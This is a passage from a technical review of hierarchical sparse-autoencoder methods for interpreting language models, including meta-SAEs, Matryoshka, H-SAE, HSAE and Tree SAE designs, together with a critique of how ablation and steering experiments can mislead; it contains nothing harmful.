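A smaller experiment by Shafran and colleagues avoids most of this problem by separating what the children share from what distinguishes them. In GPT-2 Large, they took the features for the seven days of the week and found the neurons common to all seven and the neurons exclusive to each day. They then amplified each group separately on the prompt "I think that".

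| Amplified neurons | Change in that day's logit | Average change in the other six days' logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday only | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | 1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | 2.6 | −1.2 |

The shared neurons raised all seven days' logits, by 4.7 (Sunday) to 6.0 (Friday). This doesn't follow from linearity, because even if each day's full feature promotes that day, the exclusive neurons could have produced the whole effect.

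The result supports the predictions in the earlier table that later layers read a shared parent component and that changing this component does not change the contrasts between its children. The second prediction holds only approximately, since a difference of 1.3 between Friday and Sunday changes their relative probability by a factor of 3.7.

However, the evidence for the first claim is incomplete. The experiment reports logits only for names of days, and an edit that raised every logit in the vocabulary by 5 would give the same result without changing any probability. Comparing the days with other words, and the shared neurons with an equal number of random ones, would rule this out. The experiment also amplifies neurons without removing any, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 Large depends on the shared group when it processes a real sentence about Monday.

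### Splitting latents with a meta-SAE

SNMF merges narrow features into broad ones. A meta-SAE instead looks for broad parts inside narrow latents. It is a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j m_{ij}\,\mathbf{e}_j .$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the direction of "meta-latent" $j$, and $m_{ij}$ is the strength of meta-latent $j$ in latent $i$. This stage uses no text. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a dictionary of 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four per latent.

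The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, consisted of meta-latents for science (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20) and words starting with a capital E (0.19). Meta-latents can also link the latents produced by feature splitting. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent fired on "talk" and contained one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger dictionary, it split into seven latents. All seven contained the same meta-latent, and most also contained others, such as one for verbs at the start of a sentence.

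Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also tested these decompositions by having GPT-4o-mini pick a latent from five options using descriptions of its parts. GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with those latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

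### Turning Tokyo into Paris

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues edited the model with meta-latents in what they call an informal case study. The later paper by Leask and colleagues contains no such edits. Its ablation test removes ordinary latents and measures the accuracy of probes.

The case study changes facts about Tokyo in GPT-2 Small. For comparison, switching off the whole "Tokyo" latent and switching on the "Paris" latent changed the city's country, continent, language and currency. The other edits rebuilt the Tokyo latent from its meta-latents, leaving some out and adding some from Paris. One of these edits removed the meta-latents for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added one for features of Romance languages. The table gives the log-probability of Tokyo's answer minus that of Paris's answer, so a negative number means the model gives Paris's answer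 a higher probability.

| Attribute | Unedited | Whole latent swapped | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

After the meta-latent edit, the model outputs French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still outputs Japan as its country and Asia as its continent. Swapping the whole latent could not change these attributes separately, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues conclude that meta-latents allow more precise edits.

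The edit is less selective than it appears judging by the signs of the margins alone. It reduced the country margin by 4.8, nearly as much as the 5.5 for currency, and the country answer stayed the same partly because its margin was larger to begin with. "Japan" was about 325 times as probable as "France" before the edit and only 2.7 times as probable afterward. Relative to the full swap, though, the edit's effects did differ by attribute. It produced 32% of the swap's effect on country and continent, 74% on language and 119% on currency.

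The labels of the parts also don't explain the result well. The edit removed "references to Japan", and the only original part left in the latent was one for name endings, yet the model still favored Japan. The information must have come from elsewhere, such as other latents or the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. In another edit, a part for words containing "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that this could be because "Paris" can be pronounced with an "-us" sound at the end, but they find this explanation unsatisfactory.

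They found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. If they could remove any of Tokyo's four parts and add any of the four that only Paris has, this makes 256 edits, all judged on one prompt per attribute. The search produced only four different sets of changes:

- currency
- currency and language
- currency, language and country
- all four attributes

No edit changed only the country or only the language. The answers were also improbable in absolute terms, with log-probabilities around −10, so GPT-2 Small would probably have produced something else.

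Sakata and colleagues did not test whether changing the country also changes the continent, but one of these edits offers some evidence. With the "-us" part, GPT-2 Small favored France as Tokyo's country but still favored Asia as its continent. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should have changed too. This suggests that the model stores or retrieves the two levels separately, though the evidence is weak because it comes from a single city pair and a comparison of two improbable answers.

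### Are latents atomic?

The decompositions show that many latents aren't atomic as vectors, because their directions share components with other latents. Feature absorption predicts this, since text about Einstein, for example, nearly always involves science and fame.

Whether the network uses the parts separately is a different question. Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires at a time. A meta-SAE could recover "blue" and "square" from the nine latents' directions whether later layers read color and shape separately or have a detector for each combination. This is the same ambiguity as between Readers A and B.

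The parts may not be atomic either. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts may miss something specific to a latent. A commenter on the original post noted that a small, lossy meta-SAE might find parts even in an ideal dictionary. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure connecting its features, but they don't claim that meta-latents are the true atoms. Leask and colleagues conclude only that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

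In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to make latents more atomic by training the two autoencoders together and penalizing latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firings by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248. Levinson didn't edit the model's behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new latents are closer to the units the network uses.

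### Testing the link itself

In the coverage test, Shafran and colleagues added a parent and its children in separate runs and compared the results. This tests the features at the two ends of a link but not the link itself, which comes from the factorization. A network that never combines the parent with its children could show the same coverage. In the Tokyo edits, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues changed the parts within one latent, which comes closer to testing the link because the rest of the latent stays in place. But they removed several parts at once and discarded whatever the meta-SAE couldn't reconstruct, so the effect of any one part remains unknown.

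A more direct test would subtract only the "German" component from the "Einstein" latent's contribution, leaving the unexplained remainder in place, and then ask the model about Einstein's native language and profession. If the network uses this shared component, its answer about language should weaken while its answer about profession stays the same. Removing the "science" component should do the reverse. Repeating both edits on other German scientists would show whether the components play the same role across latents, and removing random components of equal size would control for the effect of disturbing the network.

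## Dictionaries trained with a hierarchy built in

In the experiments with neuron groups and meta-latents, researchers inferred the parent-child links after training. A designer can instead build the links into a dictionary from the start, through its architecture or loss. This makes the origin of each link clear, but the link is then partly the designer's choice, and a test has to separate that choice from anything the network does.

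Four designs link parents to children in different ways. Two of them have almost the same name. H-SAE, by Muchane and colleagues, puts a small dictionary behind each parent, while HSAE, by Luo and colleagues, matches each parent to the sum of its children.

### Matryoshka dictionaries: nested reconstructions

Bussmann and colleagues put a dictionary's latents in order and require several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation alone. For group sizes $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

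$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i\le m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

plus a term that revives latents that never fire. Their main dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents and five groups, the smallest with 2,048. Those first latents have to do as well as they can without the rest, which pushes them toward broad features.

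The nesting also works against feature absorption. In the earlier algebra, the full dictionary reconstructs a child input $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$ perfectly for any degree of absorption $\delta$. But if only the parent latent, which supplies $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p}$, is in the first group, that group leaves an error of

$$\lVert \mathbf{r} + \delta\,\mathbf{p} \rVert^2 = 1+\delta^2 ,$$

which is lowest without absorption.

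In Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents firing per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

The loss used to train a Matryoshka dictionary orders the latents, but nothing in the dictionary specifies which later latent is a child of which earlier one. Researchers still have to search for parent-child pairs, usually by activation coverage.

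### H-SAE: a small dictionary behind each parent

Muchane and colleagues build the link into the architecture. Their reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j\in K(\mathbf{x})} \Big( z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + Q_j\,S_j(P_j\,\mathbf{x}) \Big).$$

$K(\mathbf{x})$ contains the 32 parent latents with the largest activations, and $z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ is the contribution of parent $j$. The matrix $P_j$ projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small dictionary $S_j$ with 16 or 64 latents selects one child. $Q_j$ then maps the result back. The child therefore adds a refinement to its parent, as in the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed for the output layer. A parent's small dictionary runs only if the parent is among the top 32.

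The loss also includes the reconstruction error of the parents alone, with a weight of 0.1, because the parents could otherwise end up only turning their small dictionaries on and off.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than flat Top-K dictionaries, had less absorption, and were more consistent across languages. When the same sentence appeared in English and French, the eight strongest latents on its last token differed by an average of 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for the flat dictionary.

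The evidence that the children are meaningful comes from examples. A "marriage" parent has children for divorce and engagement, and a "Bay Area" parent has one for Stanford. Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area, so not every child is a special case of its parent. In one example, adding a parent direction for magazines and news websites to the residual stream strongly promotes "Forbes", "Bloomberg" and "CNN" in the output. A shared parent direction should have this effect, but this is a single case without a comparison.

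### HSAE: parents matched to the sum of their children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each reconstructs the activation by itself. Each latent can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary, and an extra loss pulls the parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's contributions:

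$$\mathcal{L}_{p} = \Big\lVert f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c\in C(p)} f_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_c \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Training also replaces a random 5% of the parents' contributions to the reconstruction with the sums of their children's contributions. (The printed formula swaps the two probabilities, but the description of the method implies this reading.) Every 5,000 steps, training assigns latents new parents based on the similarity of their encoder directions, leaving the 20% with the weakest matches without a parent.

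In an H-SAE the child supplies only the refinement, but here it also has to supply the parent's content, because the parent's and child's contributions should be equal when only one child fires. If the parent contributes $\mathbf{v}$ and the child $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\,\mathbf{r}$, the extra loss is $\alpha^2$, which is tolerable because its weight is only 0.01. Ablating a "dog" latent would then remove "animal" too, much as in full absorption, even though the smaller dictionary has a separate "animal" latent.

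To evaluate the links, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and counted the errors (the Hamming distance). For example, if the true pattern over five parents is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the prediction is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the distance is 2. For the flat baseline, they trained the four dictionaries separately and linked them afterward by the same similarity rule. The table also gives the activation coverage, averaged over parent-child pairs.

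| Activations | Hamming distance, HSAE | Hamming distance, flat | Coverage, HSAE | Coverage, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 23.2 | 34.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 21.3 | 36.1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 28.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

About 50 latents fire per token in each dictionary, so if the distance counts errors per token, 21.3 is a large improvement on 36.1 but still far from a clean hierarchy. Most of the improvement comes from the extra loss. Removing that loss raises the distance at layer 13 to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raises it only to 22.2.

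A lower distance is close to what the HSAE was trained to produce, since a parent that equals the sum of its children will tend to fire when they do. It is more informative that the constraint reduced accuracy by almost nothing. At layer 13, the HSAE explained 71.3% of the variance and the flat dictionaries 71.4%, so Gemma's activations can be described about as accurately with a hierarchy as without one. But this result concerns only the activations, not how later layers use them.

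Luo and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to judge 5,000 pairs of latents. Based on the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, the model judged whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. More pairs passed from the HSAE than from the baseline. Unlike the Hamming distance, this test checks whether the links make sense to a reader, but both measures depend only on where the latents fire.

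### Tree SAE: children gated by their parents

Cao and colleagues arrange the latents of a single dictionary in layers and give each one a parent in an earlier layer or none. A child can fire only if its parent does:

$$f^*_c(\mathbf{x}) = f_c(\mathbf{x})\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f^*_p(\mathbf{x}) > 0\big].$$

Here $f_c$ is the child's activation before the gate, $f^*_c$ is its activation after the gate, and the last factor is 1 if the parent fires and 0 otherwise. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the loss sums the reconstruction errors after the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. During training, the method periodically moves children that never fire to parents that need more children.

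Every link therefore has an activation coverage of 1. The "time" latent that perfectly covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" in the earlier example comes from a Tree SAE. If training had made the political latent a child of the "time" latent, the gate itself could have contributed to the parent's faint firing on those words, because the child can help with the reconstruction only when its parent fires.

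Because coverage can hold without any shared meaning, Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take its direction $\mathbf{d}^*_c$ as the child's true concept. The pair's reconstruction score is

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}^*_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\ \mathbf{d}^*_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

which is high only if both latents write something in the direction of the child's concept. The "time" latent scored well with two genuine children, one of them for "Monday", and much worse with the political latent.

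This score isn't enough on its own either. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the "Monday" probe better than the "time" latent did, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". By this score, the prefix latent would have been the better parent, but it means something else, so Cao and colleagues require both conditions.

They then tested 100 parents per dictionary in GPT-2 Small, counting a pair as hierarchical if both decoder directions were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than Matryoshka and Top-K dictionaries. The built-in links were slightly more reliable than pairs found by a coverage search in the same Tree SAE. Tree SAEs also had better reconstruction than the other two designs and about as little absorption as the Matryoshka dictionaries. But more of their latents never fired, and some built-in links still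 violated the second condition.

The second condition improves on coverage because it compares what the latents write as well as when they fire. But the probe is trained on the same activations as the dictionary, so the later layers don't affect the score.

### Two scores that use interventions

Some standard benchmarks for dictionaries do involve interventions. Luo and colleagues report two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and RAVEL.

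SCR measures whether removing a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier. The experimenter trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all professors are men and all nurses are women, so it partly learns to detect gender. The experimenter then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures the accuracy again. As *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the score compares the improvement with the best possible one:

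$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

$A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy is 60% for the biased classifier, 70% for the ablated version and 90% for the oracle, the score is 1/3. The experimenter trains the classifier that is applied to the edited activation, so SCR doesn't depend on how the language model's later layers use the latents.

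RAVEL does run the language model. In the version Karvonen and colleagues use, the experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The final score averages how often the intended attribute changes (Cause) and how often the others stay the same (Isolation).

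The next table compares the HSAE with the flat baseline at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every column, including absorption, which Luo and colleagues report as 1 minus the absorption score.

| Latents | Absorption, HSAE | Absorption, flat | SCR, HSAE | SCR, flat | RAVEL, HSAE | RAVEL, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.272 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.539 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.582 | 0.609 |
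| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.324 | 0.338 | 0.654 | 0.661 |

The HSAE has clearly less absorption in the two larger dictionaries. On SCR, it is ahead only at the smallest size and averages 0.299 against 0.301 over the four sizes. On RAVEL, it is not ahead at any size and averages 0.596 against 0.609.

Chanin measured how much such scores vary across reruns of the same evaluation on the same Gemma dictionary. Two single runs must differ by at least 0.031 on SCR with ten ablated latents, or by 0.004 on RAVEL, for the difference to be reliable. None of the SCR differences in the table reaches 0.031, though Luo and colleagues ablated 20 latents, so the right threshold may be a little different. The RAVEL deficits at three sizes exceed 0.004, but that threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs, and retraining the HSAE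 might close a gap of 0.007.

More seriously, SCR can give better dictionaries lower scores. With ten ablated latents, it fell during training for two of the four dictionaries Chanin followed. Chanin also tested SCR on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, about two thirds of them arranged in trees. When the score used many ablated latents, dictionaries that recovered the features better tended to score lower. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use SCR, or a related score called targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues had reported large gains for Matryoshka dictionaries on these two scores, so those gains are weak evidence of better-separated concepts.

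Luo and colleagues scored each of the four levels as a separate dictionary, so even perfect scores would leave the links between parent and child features untested. Reassigning every child to a random parent after training would not change any number in the table.

### Effects that are true by construction

In a Tree SAE, setting the "animal" latent to zero always sets the "dog" latent to zero, because the gate multiplies the child by zero. This result follows from the formula and would hold for any network, including an untrained one, so it does not test whether the network uses the link between the two latents.

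Running the rest of the network doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the dictionary has learned $\mathbf{p}$ as the "animal" direction and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ as the "dog" refinement. If the experimenter zeroes the parent and lets the gate act, the reconstruction loses both. The table shows what the earlier toy read-outs would output in that case. Reader A reads the parent, and Reader B reads only the children. The later "dog" feature depends on the parent in the gated case but not in the ungated case.

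| Edit on a dog input | Activation left | Reader A | Reader B | Later "dog", gated | Later "dog", ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent zeroed, gate acts | $\mathbf{0}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the parent's contribution subtracted | $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the child's contribution subtracted | $\mathbf{p}$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

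When the gate acts, every output falls to 0, so an experimenter might conclude that a network that uses Reader B needs the parent. Subtracting only the parent's contribution, $f_p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_p$, distinguishes the networks because the child's contribution stays in the activation.

The choice of measurement can reintroduce the same problem. If the experimenter reads the later layer with another Tree SAE, its "dog" latent will be zero whenever its "animal" latent is zero, even if the network has kept the dog component intact. Measuring the logits, the latents of a flat dictionary, or the child's activation before the gate ($f_c$ instead of $f^*_c$) would avoid this.

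The four designs need different precautions.

| Design | What happens to the child latents if the parent is zeroed | What a child latent's contribution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Nothing | Mostly the refinement, if there is little absorption |
| H-SAE | They go silent if their small dictionary doesn't run | The refinement |
| HSAE | Nothing, since they belong to a separate dictionary | The parent's content and the refinement |
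| Tree SAE | They go silent | Mostly the refinement |

In an H-SAE, the effect of ablating a parent depends on how the ablation is coded. Removing parent $j$ from $K(\mathbf{x})$ also removes its child, but setting $z_j$ to zero after the selection leaves the child in place. In an HSAE, subtracting a parent's contribution and then a child's would remove much of the same content twice, because the two levels are alternative descriptions of one activation.

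A useful control would compare the child's assigned parent with an unrelated parent that fires equally strongly on the same token. The experimenter could subtract the assigned parent's contribution in some runs and the unrelated parent's in others. If later "dog" features weaken equally in both cases, the result gives no evidence that the network uses the link between the child and its assigned parent.

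### A classifier that reads the concepts directly

In some models, silencing child features by rule does change the output, because the output depends only on those features. A concept bottleneck model, for example, scores an image on a list of named concepts, then uses a simple classifier to compute the class from those scores alone. A user can correct a wrong score and get a new prediction.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a hierarchy to this design. They use an existing vision-language model that embeds images and words in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin, so a branching tree fits well. Each concept has a cone, and an image activates the concept if it lies inside or close to the cone. Broad concepts lie nearer the origin and have wider cones. With their settings, a concept at a distance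 of 0.27 has a cone with a half-angle of 70°, and one at 0.5 has a half-angle of 30°. The score of concept $i$ is

$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the image's angle from the cone's axis, $\omega_i$ the half-angle and $\eta$ a constant that sets how strict the test is.

When a user suppresses a parent, the model also sets to zero every concept that satisfies

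$$\phi(\text{child},\text{parent}) < \eta_{\text{text}}\;\omega(\text{parent}),$$

meaning every concept that lies in the parent's cone. The factor $\eta_{\text{text}}$ increases with the parent's distance from the origin, at a rate fitted to 10,000 WordNet pairs.

Because the classifier is linear, one can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose "animal" has a score of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 for the class "kennel", and "dog" has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 2. Suppressing only "animal" lowers the "kennel" logit by 0.04. The rule also switches off "dog", so the logit falls by $0.04 + 1.2 = 1.24$, almost all of it due to "dog".

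Uyterlinde and colleagues tested this on misclassified images by suppressing concepts that had contributed to the error but weren't in the picture. This corrected the class of 19% more images than in a flat model, while suppressing random concepts had little effect. The two models also differ in how they score concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Adding a similar rule based on WordNet to the flat model didn't help, but only 101 of its 613 concepts for one dataset appear in WordNet.

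The scores only partly follow the hierarchy. On a dataset of scenes, the parent was active for 84% of the active children under the loosest setting and 17% under the strictest. For the flat model, the figures were 63% and 8%.

The rule makes the model easier to correct, as intended, but it provides no evidence about the underlying vision-language model, because the intervention happens after that model has run. With a sparse dictionary, by contrast, the language model never receives the latents' values, only the activation that the experimenter rebuilds from them.

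### Steering a parent's children together

One 2026 study does steer along built-in links and measure the effect in the model's own output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, work with models that take images as well as text. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who measured the linearity of MLP neurons.) They train an ordinary dictionary on activations and, at the same time, a second one on the decoder directions of the first:

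$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1(\mathbf{x}) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert \mathbf{d}_j - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_j \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S_j \Big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the first dictionary's usual loss, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_j$ is the second dictionary's reconstruction of direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, and $S_j$ penalises that dictionary's activity. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two levels. The second dictionary resembles a meta-SAE, but each latent in the first dictionary has one parent in the second, such as "vehicle" for "truck" and "jeep". Training the two levels together produced more coherent groups than clustering the directions afterward.

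For the steering test, Zhao and colleagues chose ten parents in Qwen3-VL-4B and 100 photographs for each. They raised or lowered all of a parent's children at once and had the model describe the photograph. Gemini-2.5-Flash then judged whether the parent concept had appeared in the description or disappeared from it.

| Steered latents | Concept appeared | Concept disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
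| Random group of the same size | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Matched group from a Matryoshka dictionary | 40.7% | 25.2% |
| Best single child | 58.4% | 35.6% |
| All children of the parent | 67.8% | 40.5% |

The random groups rule out a general effect of disturbing the model as the reason a concept appears. For disappearance, random groups account for 12.4 of the 40.5 percentage points. The dictionary's groups therefore contain latents that later layers process as related to the parent concept.

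It is less certain how much the grouping adds, because steering the best single child achieves most of the effect. Steering several latents with similar directions makes a larger edit than steering one, so the extra 9.4 points could come from the larger edit alone. Steering the single child with the same total edit size would show whether they do.

Zhao and colleagues steered the children and measured the parent concept. The reverse test would be to add the parent's own direction from the second dictionary and measure the children. If later layers use a shared "vehicle" direction, adding it should make both "truck" and "jeep" more likely in the description and keep their relative probability about the same.

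## How ablation and steering results can mislead

In Zhao and colleagues' steering test, even random groups of latents sometimes removed the parent concept, so a change in the output does not by itself establish a parent-child link. Recent experiments on dictionary latents show several other ways to reach a wrong conclusion about a parent and child, although none of these experiments was designed to test a hierarchy.

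### Redundancy

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how the chat model Gemma-3-4B represents who is speaking: the default assistant, a role-play persona or a story character. They used dictionaries of 65,000 latents at three of the model's 34 layers. They decided against ablation because, in a preliminary check, removing one latent rarely changed a behavior they knew depended on it. They give no figures for this check but suggest two reasons for the result. Several latents may carry parts of the same content, so the others remain when one is removed. The same information may also be present at several tokens, so the model can recover it from one token after it is removed at another.

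Suppose the "animal" component is present at both "dog" and "barked" in a sentence, and later layers can use either. Ablating the "animal" latent only at "dog" would leave the later "dog" feature unchanged, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that this feature doesn't depend on its parent, "animal". To guard against this error, the experimenter can remove the parent direction itself, whichever latents supply it, at every token from "dog" onward.

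Ablating a whole group of latents also helps, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found with Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model has to find a group among distractors and output its label. Nine latents of a Top-K dictionary fired on at least 90% of the prompts. Ablating these nine at the last token reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine latents that fire about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

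### Overlap

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained dictionaries on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. Most latents fired for only one concept, so they looked well separated by that measure.

The team then steered with the most influential latent for each concept value, such as "science" or "past tense", by setting it to five times its highest activation. Probes on the last layer measured the effect on every concept. If steering for value $i$ changes the log-probability of value $j$ by $\Delta_j$, the selectivity score is

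$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j|},$$

where the sum covers the values of the other concepts. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of 12 settings. At 0.25, the changes in unrelated values add up to four times the intended change. Each sum has seven to nine terms, so a typical unrelated value moves about half as much as the target. Such strong steering may have increased the interference.

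With this much overlap, adding an "animal" direction could raise a later "dog" feature even if the two aren't linked, and it might also raise "truck" and "past tense". An experimenter who records only "dog" would miss the other increases, so the measurements have to include features from unrelated families.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00), which they take as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. But additivity doesn't show that a parent and child direction are distinct, because any two vectors have additive effects in a linear network, even two copies of the same vector.

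The same experiment would be more useful for detecting gating. In the earlier toy network, the gated dog feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}\cdot\mathbf{x}-1)$. Starting from $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{0}$, adding $\mathbf{p}$ or $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ alone leaves the feature at 0, but adding both raises it to 1, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. The ungated feature is 1 both with $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ alone and with the two together, so the separate effects add up to the combined effect.

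### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal's toy experiment, described in the first section, found latents that point in a feature's direction but don't activate when the feature is present. The figure of 17 out of 22 given there for the degraded dictionary needs correcting because it includes features whose best match was poor. A rerun that required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 found such latents for 3 of 18 matched features in the degraded dictionary and 2 of 22 in the good one.

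The two cases in the good dictionary have the same cause. The toy network represented features 1 and 8 by nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and the dictionary learned one latent for both. Because of the ReLU, this latent fires only for feature 1, so ablating it on an input with feature 8 has no effect. But setting it to a negative value raises feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changes the other outputs on average.

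Bal's first steering code matched latents by the absolute value of the cosine and then always pushed them in the positive direction, even when the cosine was negative. In a test case with a weight of −0.82, this pushed the output below zero. The final ReLU then set it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Steering with the correct sign gave a positive effect.

A family with two children has the same geometry. If the parent vector is the average of the dog and cat vectors, then

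$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} = -(\mathbf{v}_{\text{cat}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}).$$

A dictionary might represent the axis between cat and dog with one latent that fires only on dogs. Because the cat and dog refinements point in opposite directions, the latent would also perfectly match the cat refinement by absolute cosine. Ablating it on a sentence about a cat would do nothing, and steering it upward would make the model treat the cat more like a dog. An experimenter could wrongly conclude from these results that later layers don't use the cat refinement. Recording how often the latent fires when the feature is present and keeping the sign of the match prevent this error. The confusion is less likely with four equally spaced children, whose refinements have a cosine of only −1/3 with one another.

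Bal also audited a published GPT-2 Small dictionary, using 83 concepts and a lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the nearest to eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A parent and child could therefore share a nearest latent, which might explain the identical shifts in Zhang's injections. Reporting the cosine between the two injected directions would show whether they were the same.

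### Effects that change with the prompt

Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in up to 64 prompts and compared the changes in the logits. The latents came from three dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of latents helped change a city's country in the RAVEL benchmark, and the other fired consistently in tasks such as copying a word from the prompt.

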